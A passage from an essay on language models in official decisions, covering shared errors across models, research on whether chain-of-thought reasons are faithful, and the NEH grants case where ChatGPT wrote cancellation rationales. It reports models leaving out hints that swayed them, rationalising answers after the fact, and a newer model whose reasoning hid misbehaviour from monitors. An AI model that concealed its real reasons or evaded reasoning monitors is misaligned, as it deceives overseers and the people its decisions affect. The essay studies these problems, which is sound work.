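Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

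The researchers then had 20 language models rank real CVs for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20 per cent, though every firm may have been right to reject some of those applicants. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would have had no interview.

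Two other results from Kim and colleagues favour similar models. Firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection. Disagreement between firms also mostly helped people with the time and money to keep applying. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

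Shared errors also weaken second opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judge whether answers are correct, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A correlation of 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. The standard formula for the number of independent judges worth the same as n correlated ones is

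n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

so ten models in agreement are worth about as much as three or four independent ones. These models were not deciding legal cases, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

A different type of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with programs sold specifically for making judgments. The language models repeated nearly all of one such program's confident errors. The human raters who supplied the right answers sometimes disagreed, which may explain part of the overlap. Still, an office that wants an independent check on a model's refusal should not assume that a second model will provide one.

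### Equally good models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and agree about most people, yet disagree about some. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models assess the same 100 loan applicants. Each misjudges 10 people, including 4 whom both misjudge. Each model is therefore wrong about 6 people whom the other gets right, so they disagree about 12. The lender can't use accuracy to choose between the models, but its choice determines whether those 12 people get loans.

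The choice can be trivial, such as the random number that starts training. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measured the effect using Swiss records of unemployed people. They imagined an agency that predicts who will stay out of work for at least a year and offers help to the quarter at highest predicted risk. For each of three common types of model, they trained 11 versions on different random samples of the data. The 11 versions gave conflicting decisions for 6.8 per cent of people when the model was a simple weighted formula, 15 per cent when it was a collection of decision trees and 39 per cent when it was a single tree.

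Each version was trained on only half the available data, which probably exaggerates the disagreement. But even 6.8 per cent is a lot of people if chance differences in training determine whether they get help.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue for reversing such refusals by counting how many models must be wrong. If a lender trains ten equally good models and six would refuse an applicant while four would approve her, at least four must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong.

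That is a good reason to review her case, but it only weakly supports reversing the decision. The figure can never exceed 50 per cent, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It can also fall as her case gets stronger. If nine models would approve her and the lender uses the only one that refuses, the guaranteed chance of error for a random model falls to 10 per cent. She would do better to argue from the nine approvals, if she could find out about them.

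The lender could answer that it has a good reason to prefer its own model, for instance that the model is easier to read or treats groups more fairly. If it does, the argument from Freiesleben and colleagues does not apply. The lender could also answer that approving everyone whom any of its models would accept would lower its standard, without any sign that these applicants are better risks.

The cost of training several models matters less for a large lender, which probably trains many versions before choosing one. The objection about standards is a good argument against reversing decisions automatically, but not against having a person read the disputed files. Someone outside the lender would also need to check which models it compared, because a lender that compares only nearly identical models will find no disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at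 random, without regard to the applicant's details.

None of this applies to an income limit. If two programs disagree about whether 1,900 is above 2,000, one of them is wrong, and the claimant can say which.

### Drawing lots

If chance already decides some cases, an agency could draw lots openly. Jain and colleagues propose this for scarce goods such as training places and some medical treatments. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who held that a person with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. If one patient has a 51 per cent chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49 per cent, always choosing the first gives the second patient's claim no weight. A weighted lottery would give each patient a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim.

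Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objected that this works badly when claims are very unequal. If the figures were 99 and 1 per cent, a win for the patient with the weaker claim would be very unfair to the other. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving places directly to people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off, or among those about whom equally good models disagree. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when one claim is stronger.

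With the collections of decision trees on the Swiss data, 32 per cent of the places went by lottery to people for whom the models gave different results. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for a year fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. The agency would therefore lose almost nothing by using the lottery, because the precise ranking of those people contained very little information about who would stay unemployed.

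If a person loses a lottery, the explanation "You were not drawn" may be faithful, but she can't argue with it. She can still dispute the weight the agency gave her, if it tells her the figure and what went into it, and an auditor can check whether the draw was rigged. She would also know that chance decided her case. Had a fixed model refused her, the result would have been just as accidental, but the agency could have sent her a list of reasons.

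A lottery does not correct wrong data. Someone whose file contains another person's debt may have a very low chance of selection in every draw, or never be entered in one. A lottery is also unsuitable for deciding what a person is owed. Jain and colleagues rule it out for criminal trials because each defendant must be judged separately. For the same reason, it is unsuitable for any benefit that the law promises to everyone who meets the conditions.

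### Language models as judges

A language model might also reason differently from the many officials it replaces. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in 2025 by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed precedent and gave little weight to the defendant's character, much as law students had, whereas his character had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it behave more like the judges, but this did not work.

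In a 2026 follow-up on a different legal problem, the newer GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

In these cases the models followed the law more closely than the judges did, which is what a claimant with a good legal argument would want. But a court system that gave every case to one model would apply that model's approach to mercy everywhere. Two simulated cases also provide little evidence about how models handle disputed facts, which many appeals depend on.

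A single model can also give different answers to the same question. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked leading models of 2024 about 500 hard legal disputes drawn from real cases, repeating each question word for word. The models did not always favour the same side, even on the setting meant to make their answers as repeatable as possible. Newer models may be more consistent, but the claim that algorithms eliminate noise is true of a fixed formula and not necessarily of a language model.

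Variation between runs of the same model does not protect a claimant in the way a second official might. The runs share the same training and probably many of the same errors, and the office decides how many times to run the model. Suppose a model refuses a certain claim in 70 per cent of runs. An office that runs it up to three times and stops at the first refusal will refuse the claim 97 per cent of the time. If the office keeps only the last answer, the file will show one refusal and no sign of disagreement. A claimant could discover the earlier runs only if the office had to record them all.

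## Whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones it acted on

A record of every run would show when a language model had given conflicting answers, but the reasons for each answer would still be text the model generated. Whether those reasons match what produced the answer depends partly on whether the model wrote the reasons or the answer first.

### Verdict first or reasons first

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one, often with some randomness.

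Suppose the benefit office gives a model the claimant's file and demands a "Yes" or "No" before any explanation, as one prompt for screening American humanities grants did. The probability of a particular verdict and explanation is

P(verdict | file) × P(explanation | file, verdict)

where the bar means "given". The explanation does not appear in the first term, so it cannot have caused the verdict. If the model computes 55 per cent for "No" and 45 per cent for "Yes", the software could pick either, and the model will then explain whichever it picked. A claimant who gets a confident refusal has no way of knowing how close it was.

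The explanation can still be accurate, because the model computes it from the same file and may use the same facts again, but this is not guaranteed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers such as 36 and 59. Measurements inside the model showed that it relied partly on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next.

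An office could ask for the reasons first instead, which changes the calculation to

P(reasoning | file) × P(verdict | file, reasoning)

Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before it answers a chain of thought. By 2023, some prompts asked for the decision first and others asked for the reasoning first. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) uses a default prompt that requires an immediate "yes" or "no", and other prompts that make the model write out its reasoning before it decides. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long reasoning before they answer.

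When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, the reasoning can affect the verdict. But the model still has the file when it gives the verdict, so the verdict can also depend on something the reasoning leaves out. The model may also be likely to refuse from the start and write reasoning that leads to a refusal. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that reasoning does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. The researchers tested whether it did by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and seeing what answer the model gave. If the answer had stopped changing by the second sentence, the rest of the reasoning probably had no effect on it.

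### Planting a hint

Nisbett and Wilson found what people left out of their reasons by changing something and checking whether anyone mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues used a similar method on language models in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, they arranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and, like the passers-by who preferred the stockings on the right, never mentioned position.

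Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He first asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without any hint. He then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a Stanford professor believed it was correct. If the model switched to the hinted answer, he counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The score is

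switched answers with reasoning that acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

or 7,161 ÷ 10,276, about 70 per cent. The scores for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not reliably do better.

The most often quoted figures are lower. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Chua and Evans got 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and Young got 74.8 per cent. Young suggests his figure may be higher because his hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. A second scoring method also raised his 70 per cent figure to 83 per cent. So none of these numbers is a fixed property of a model. But all three studies found that DeepSeek-R1 often left out something that had changed its answer.

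How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. When Young told them that they had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation, and they switched to it, they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning only 35.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion and 79.4 per cent for an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. The first result is the most worrying for appeals, because an appeal file normally contains the original refusal. A model reviewing the case could follow that refusal and write reasons that look like a fresh assessment.

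Cornish and Rogers (2025) found an even larger difference with 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6 per cent of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2 per cent. When the hint was helpful, someone reading the reasoning would usually think the model had solved the puzzle without help.

Young also searched both the reasoning and the final answers for words linked to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include much of the working. Either way, a refusal letter is more like the final answer than the reasoning, so an office that keeps only the letter may be discarding the text that mentioned what influenced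 the decision.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reversed the first, so one correct answer was always "Yes" and the other "No". Each model answered every question ten times.

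One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered "No" in 99 per cent of attempts. In the published example, its stated reason was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "No" in 63 per cent of attempts. This time its stated reason was that "south of" had no real meaning for places on different continents. Either explanation might persuade someone who saw only that one.

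The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to that type of question. On this strict test, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13 per cent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. These rates are not comparable with hint scores, which count only answers that a hint has changed. The researchers acknowledge that changing the wording may also have changed which facts the model retrieved. In that case, the model could have reached a wrong answer through the reasoning it stated.

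### Loan applications with one detail changed

Of these experiments, the one in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an official decision. The researchers had seven models decide on job candidates, university applicants and 2,500 invented loan applications. Their software made two versions of an application, meant to differ only in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing, and compared the decisions.

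In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's stated reasoning for the refusal was that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was too serious to overcome, while its reasoning for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Religion did not appear as a reason in either.

One such pair proves little, because a model may change its answer by chance. But chance changes should go in both directions about equally often. Over the 2,500 applications, Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or roughly 90 more changes in that direction than in the other. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

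These effects are small, so the financial reasons may have been the real ones in most cases. A language model also wrote the altered applications and could have changed more than the researchers intended, although they discarded 42 per cent of the candidate factors after a quality check. But if a benefit office's model were similarly biased towards formal writing, a claimant who wrote badly could be refused for that reason and get a letter that gave her rent as the reason. She could not detect this from the letter, because she would never see the decision on a better-written version of her claim.

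### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also measure activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The measurements showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would produce the suggested answer.

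Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked how early a model's answer can be predicted. They took the activations of five small models just before the reasoning began, and calculated

direction = average activations before a final "yes" − average activations before a final "no"

They then scored new questions by how closely the model's activations on each one matched this direction. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on whether a statement contained an anachronism, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Deduction was also where written reasoning helped most overall, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent.

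The researchers next pushed the activations along this direction while the model was writing, which often reversed its answer. Some of the reasoning then included invented facts to support the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. This resembles choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they did not make. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. The intervention reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the reversal. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) could predict from activations, before the model had written anything, whether it would rationalise a planted hint.

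These results show that a model can have something like an answer before it writes its reasons, but those reasons may still be the ones it acted on. The early answer may also not be final. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Forcing a model's activations in one direction shows what can change its answer, which may not be what normally changes it.

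In at least one system, the decision seems to form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that measurements taken three-quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision hardly better than the input text alone, while the score at the end was 0.976. *Why2Speak* also warns that measurements taken after the reasoning may only pick up what the model has just written.

### The case for written reasoning

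Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A short text cannot include everything that happened inside a model, and a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option C, and those arguments might then produce the answer C without any mention of the professor. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of such indirect effects, and also found that some reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests, such as whether the answer changed when they deleted the reasoning.

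Failing to mention a hint does not make the whole text false, but a claimant may need exactly the part that is missing. Nisbett and Wilson's students did find the cold teacher's accent irritating, but nobody could have learned from their reports that his coldness was the cause.

Their argument from repeated attempts is weaker. With the professor hint, one model had nearly a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning it, a chance of only 13 per cent would be enough:

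1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A claimant normally gets one letter. More attempts made little difference for two other kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

Written reasoning is easiest to defend for tasks that a model cannot do without it. If a model has to add up forty payments, deduct the exempt ones and compare the total with a limit, it may need the written subtotals to reach the right answer, and a reader can check them for a payment counted twice. The weak early predictions on logical deduction fit this view. Even then, the reasoning may omit something that affected the result.

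This is less reassuring for benefit claims. A reviewer least needs to trust the model's reasoning when it does arithmetic, because she can redo the sum. But a model might judge whether a claimant seems honest or in need without working through any steps, and the reviewer has no calculation to repeat for that judgment.

### Newer models

A better model may write less informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading its reasoning. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

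OpenAI added that the findings came largely from tests where it had told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It had found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. The tests were about misconduct, so they do not measure how often Astra would give the wrong reason for refusing a benefit, but they weaken the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve.

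Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can let a model do more computation between one written token and the next. Some safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### What this means for an official file

An office that files a model's reasoning has a useful record of what the model wrote, but the record does not prove which reason the model acted on. The office should still keep the full reasoning with the letter, if it can get it. Some companies give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may itself leave something out.

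The experiments do not provide an error rate for official decisions. Most used short questions with one correct answer, while a benefit decision may involve years of conflicting evidence and a legal test that calls for judgment. The loan applications were closer to official decisions, but they were invented, and no applicant challenged a refusal. None of these studies gave officials the same files and compared how often the officials' and the models' stated reasons omitted something, so the models might do better or worse than the people they replace.

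The most useful experiment not yet done would be on appeals. Researchers could give a model real appeal files with and without the original refusal, then count how often including the refusal changed the verdict and how often the model's written reasons mentioned it.

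## Official decisions with reasons written by language models

The prompt that required a "Yes" or "No" before any explanation was used in the largest mass cancellation of grants in the history of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, archives and museums. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, and ChatGPT had written reasons for many of the cancellations. Scholars' associations and individual grant holders sued. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) gives an unusually full account because the judge had the officials' emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony as well as their letters.

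### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

A grant application to the NEH normally goes through a panel of specialists, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chairperson decides. Grant cancellations were very rare. One senior official could remember only a couple in about twenty years, and the examples he recalled involved recipients who had broken their grant terms.

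In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office under the President, to speed up the work. Both were in their twenties and had never worked on grants. Fox had already searched the project descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and had sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

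Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and include an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

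Some of ChatGPT's answers were bizarre. It answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, with an explanation that only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered "Yes" for an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for a medical humanities course because it would improve students' well-being.

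McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". The wording of the question may be enough to explain the results. Almost any humanities project relates to diversity or inclusion "at all" if those words are undefined, and 120 characters leave no room to weigh competing considerations. ChatGPT also had to give its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

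### The chairman's signature

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He replied on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale itself made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

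Up to a point, the written reasons worked here much as people hope such reasons will. McDonald read some bad reasons, saw that they did not support the result, and objected. Congress had given him the power to make grants, but his objection failed because two men without that power had taken over the decision.

Fox sent the cancellation notices under McDonald's name from addresses outside the agency's email system. McDonald testified that "presumably the people at DOGE" had typed his signature. According to one version of the notice, the recipients' grants no longer served the agency's priorities, and the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. That version also included the claim that each grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had complied.

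That notice did not mention DEI. A historian who received it would reasonably have looked for a breach of her grant agreement. She had no way of knowing that ChatGPT had labelled her project, so she could not argue that the label was wrong.

ChatGPT's explanation may not have been the operative ground for her cancellation either. McMahon writes that the government cancelled 1,057 grants because of the DEI label and for no other reason. However, DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so presumably none of those 40 had the label. That leaves roughly 420 unlabelled grants that DOGE cancelled and 40 that it kept:

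420 ÷ (420 + 40) ≈ 91 per cent

The result is approximate because these figures come from different lists, but it suggests that a grant without the label still had about a nine in ten chance of cancellation. McDonald said he understood the aim to be "a clean slate" after the Biden administration. For many of the 1,057 grants, ChatGPT may therefore have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened whatever it answered.

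### What the ruling decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government. She held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants, because Congress had given it none. She also held that the cancellations violated recipients' freedom of speech, because the government had penalised them for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived connection with the previous administration.

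She also held that the government had violated equal protection by sorting grants according to race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black people in Louisiana. ChatGPT's stated reason was that the film explored an event that had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath that this made the film DEI, because it was "focused on a singular race".

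None of these holdings requires an agency to give better reasons. DOGE would have lacked the authority to cancel the grants even if ChatGPT had written 1,057 careful and persuasive rationales. The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the kind of claim to which Chenery and State Farm usually apply. McMahon did not decide that claim. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won everything the claim could have given them.

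The opinion's discussion of reasons comes mostly from an earlier dispute over documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. They did not show how the grants were selected or mention ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that she could not review the decision on that record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. She later wrote that without the missing material she could not have determined whether the stated justifications were the real ones, and compared the case to the dispute over the census question.

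Other claimants could use that part of the opinion to demand the prompts and answers behind a decision. But it covers only what an agency must give a court after somebody sues. It does not require the agency to tell anyone else that a language model wrote the reasons.

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, who blamed the devil for her actions, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked it, written the question and adopted the answers, and neither Fox nor the government could identify a case in which he had disagreed with a rationale and kept the grant. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* suggests that her answer could set a precedent for other cases about artificial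 intelligence.

An office should be held responsible for the decisions its software makes. If it could blame the software for a discriminatory refusal, it would have a strong reason not to examine the software. But holding the office responsible doesn't establish whether the reasons it gave were true. If a benefit office refuses a claimant because of an income figure but sends her a letter about her job and rent, accepting full responsibility for the letter doesn't tell her about the income figure.

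Using ChatGPT also helped the plaintiffs, because the spreadsheets preserved the exact question and hundreds of answers, many of which named a race, religion or sex as the problem. If Fox and Cavanaugh had discussed the descriptions and chosen which grants to cancel themselves, they might have left only a list of cancelled grants. A more careful official could have asked ChatGPT for explanations that didn't mention race, religion or sex, and the plaintiffs would have had a harder case.

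The ruling orders the government to withdraw the notices and inform everyone affected, and forbids it to cancel the grants again on similar grounds. It does not order immediate payment, and recipients who want to enforce their grants as contracts may have to bring a separate case in another court. The government can still cancel a particular grant for a lawful reason that applies to it. An appeal court could disagree with the ruling, which came from a trial court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists the associations' case as ongoing.

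### Invented duties and invented rules

In the grants case, sworn testimony and documents established that a language model had written the reasons. It is usually much harder to tell whether one did. In March 2026 a Canadian refusal of permanent residence drew attention because its reasons listed invented job duties. Language models make this kind of mistake, but an officer could produce the same letter by pasting a paragraph from somebody else's file.

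Canada's immigration department says that its software sorts applications and helps officers process them, and that officers decide whether to refuse them. Even if that is right, an officer can decide to refuse an application and leave a program to write the explanation. This kind of delegation reinforced judges' biases in Liu's experiment.

Since 2025 the department has sent officers' notes with many refusals of visas and permits, so those applicants no longer have to request them separately. This is an improvement because an applicant can spot errors in the notes, such as a job she has never done. The notes would be less useful if the same program wrote both the notes and the refusal letter, since the two would then agree whether or not either was accurate.

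The number of immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court has risen sharply, and people disagree about why. Some lawyers blame hurried refusals made with the help of software. But a rise in applications or in the refusal rate would also send more people to court, even if officers wrote all their reasons themselves. The number of cases therefore shows little about the quality of the reasons. A better test would compare how often the court overturns refusals from offices that use a particular tool with how often it overturns those from similar offices that don't.

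The court has been reluctant to treat software as a separate issue. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit partly because officers had used a processing tool called Chinook. The judge found that an officer had made the decision. He added that a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any part artificial intelligence had played. That test is sensible if the reasons show how the officer reached the decision. But if a program can write reasonable-sounding reasons for any outcome, a court that checks only their reasonableness may never discover a problem.

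In March 2026 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a case in which a municipality had cited rules that did not exist. Invented rules are among the easier errors to catch, because anyone can look them up. Only the applicant, or someone with her file, can catch an invented job duty. The letter about the benefit claimant's job and rent would be harder to catch than either, because it contains nothing invented.

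### Five minutes for a ruling

Nevada has planned to use a language model in appeals by people refused unemployment benefit. In 2024 its employment department contracted with Google for a system that would draft rulings from transcripts of appeal hearings for the referee, who decides the appeal. The department promised that a person would review every draft. One of its managers said the system could in some cases cut the time spent writing a ruling from several hours to about five minutes.

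Lawyers who represent claimants in Nevada pointed out that the department would save that much time only if the review was superficial. Nobody can reread the transcript of an hour-long hearing in five minutes, so a referee who takes five minutes has to rely on memory or trust the draft. She heard the witnesses, so she may well notice if the draft gives the wrong result, but she is less likely to notice if it misstates when the claimant complained to her employer.

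A small mistake of that kind can be hard to correct. A court reviewing a referee's ruling normally accepts the referee's findings of fact, because the referee heard the evidence. If the program invented the date and the referee missed it, the judge may defer to a finding that no human made.

A referee who has already reached her decision and knows her reasons could still dictate them and let the program tidy up the prose. She could then check the draft against what she had said, which takes much less time than checking it against the whole hearing. The risk is greater when the program proposes the result and the reasons together, because agreeing is then much less work than disagreeing.

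### Who or what should do the reasoning

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale wants people to do the reasoning in legal decisions. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), he argued that the rule of law depends on relationships between people and on legitimate government, as well as on processing information correctly. On this view, even if a program were perfectly accurate, someone who loses a benefit would still be owed an answer from a person who has considered her case and can be held responsible for that answer.

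The grants case is evidence against the view that a human presence is enough. Fox defended some of ChatGPT's reasons when lawyers asked him about them, and the notices had a person's name at the bottom. But the recipients lacked a person who knew the subject, had read the application and had the power to say no. Pasquale's argument is persuasive if "human reasoner" means someone like that, though many offices had no such person long before they bought a language model.

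Ascher and Lewis find that the law already sets a minimum of human involvement. The ruling on the grants supports a limited version of this claim. Congress had given the decision to a particular official, and McMahon refused to treat others' use of his signature as his decision, calling his name "a fig leaf". But she did not say how much an authorized official has to read. If McDonald had skimmed ChatGPT's lists and freely approved them, her holding about DOGE's authority might not have applied, although the objections about speech and equal protection would have remained.

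Cary Coglianese, who with Lai advised officials to compare algorithms with the people they would replace, is more willing to let machines decide. He does not consider a chatbot's answer a sufficient basis for an official decision, but he accepts tools that an agency has validated by testing them on the task and finding that they do it well.

Fox's prompt would have failed such a test. By McMahon's account, Fox used it on grants that NEH staff had already rated not applicable, so every "Yes" contradicted the judgment of someone who knew more about the subject. The staff could have been wrong, but to find out, Fox would have needed an agreed definition of DEI and people to check a sample of the applications against it.

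Coglianese's position seems the most practical for deciding cases, because its test is whether people would get better decisions. It is less satisfactory for writing reasons. If a tool reaches the right result in 98 of 100 test claims, that score doesn't show whether its letters give the real grounds for the two wrong decisions, whose recipients most need an accurate letter. An agency would have to validate the explanations separately, and the experiments with planted hints suggest that many would fail.

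An office that only compares income with a limit can avoid the problem by printing the two figures. Pasquale's argument for having a responsible person is much stronger when the decision depends on judging someone's honesty or need.

### When plausible reasons cost almost nothing

The time it took to write reasons used to limit what an office could do. If Fox and Cavanaugh had split the 1,057 labelled grants and spent an hour writing a reason for each, they would have needed about 13 weeks of full-time work. They had three weeks between their first meeting with the NEH's leaders and the cancellations. A duty to explain each case would have forced them to slow down, cancel fewer grants or send something obviously inadequate. With ChatGPT, they could avoid that choice, although they sent recipients a standard notice anyway.

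The same thing could happen to general rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" instead of perfect. Agencies make rules slowly, so there is a reasonable case for this. But Phillips and Moffa could treat the long hours the SEC spent on its buyback rule as some sign of care. If a program can write a 179-page explanation in an afternoon, the explanation's length is no longer evidence that anyone thought about the problem.

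The legal tests are also weaker when reasons take little effort to write. The Chenery rule has been useful partly because an agency's staff often didn't have the time or foresight to write down every possible defence beforehand. A language model can write them all before the letter goes out, even if the office has already decided the outcome. It can also add a paragraph on each alternative that an agency is expected to address under State Farm, and a judge will find it hard to tell whether anyone considered those alternatives or the program only mentioned them.

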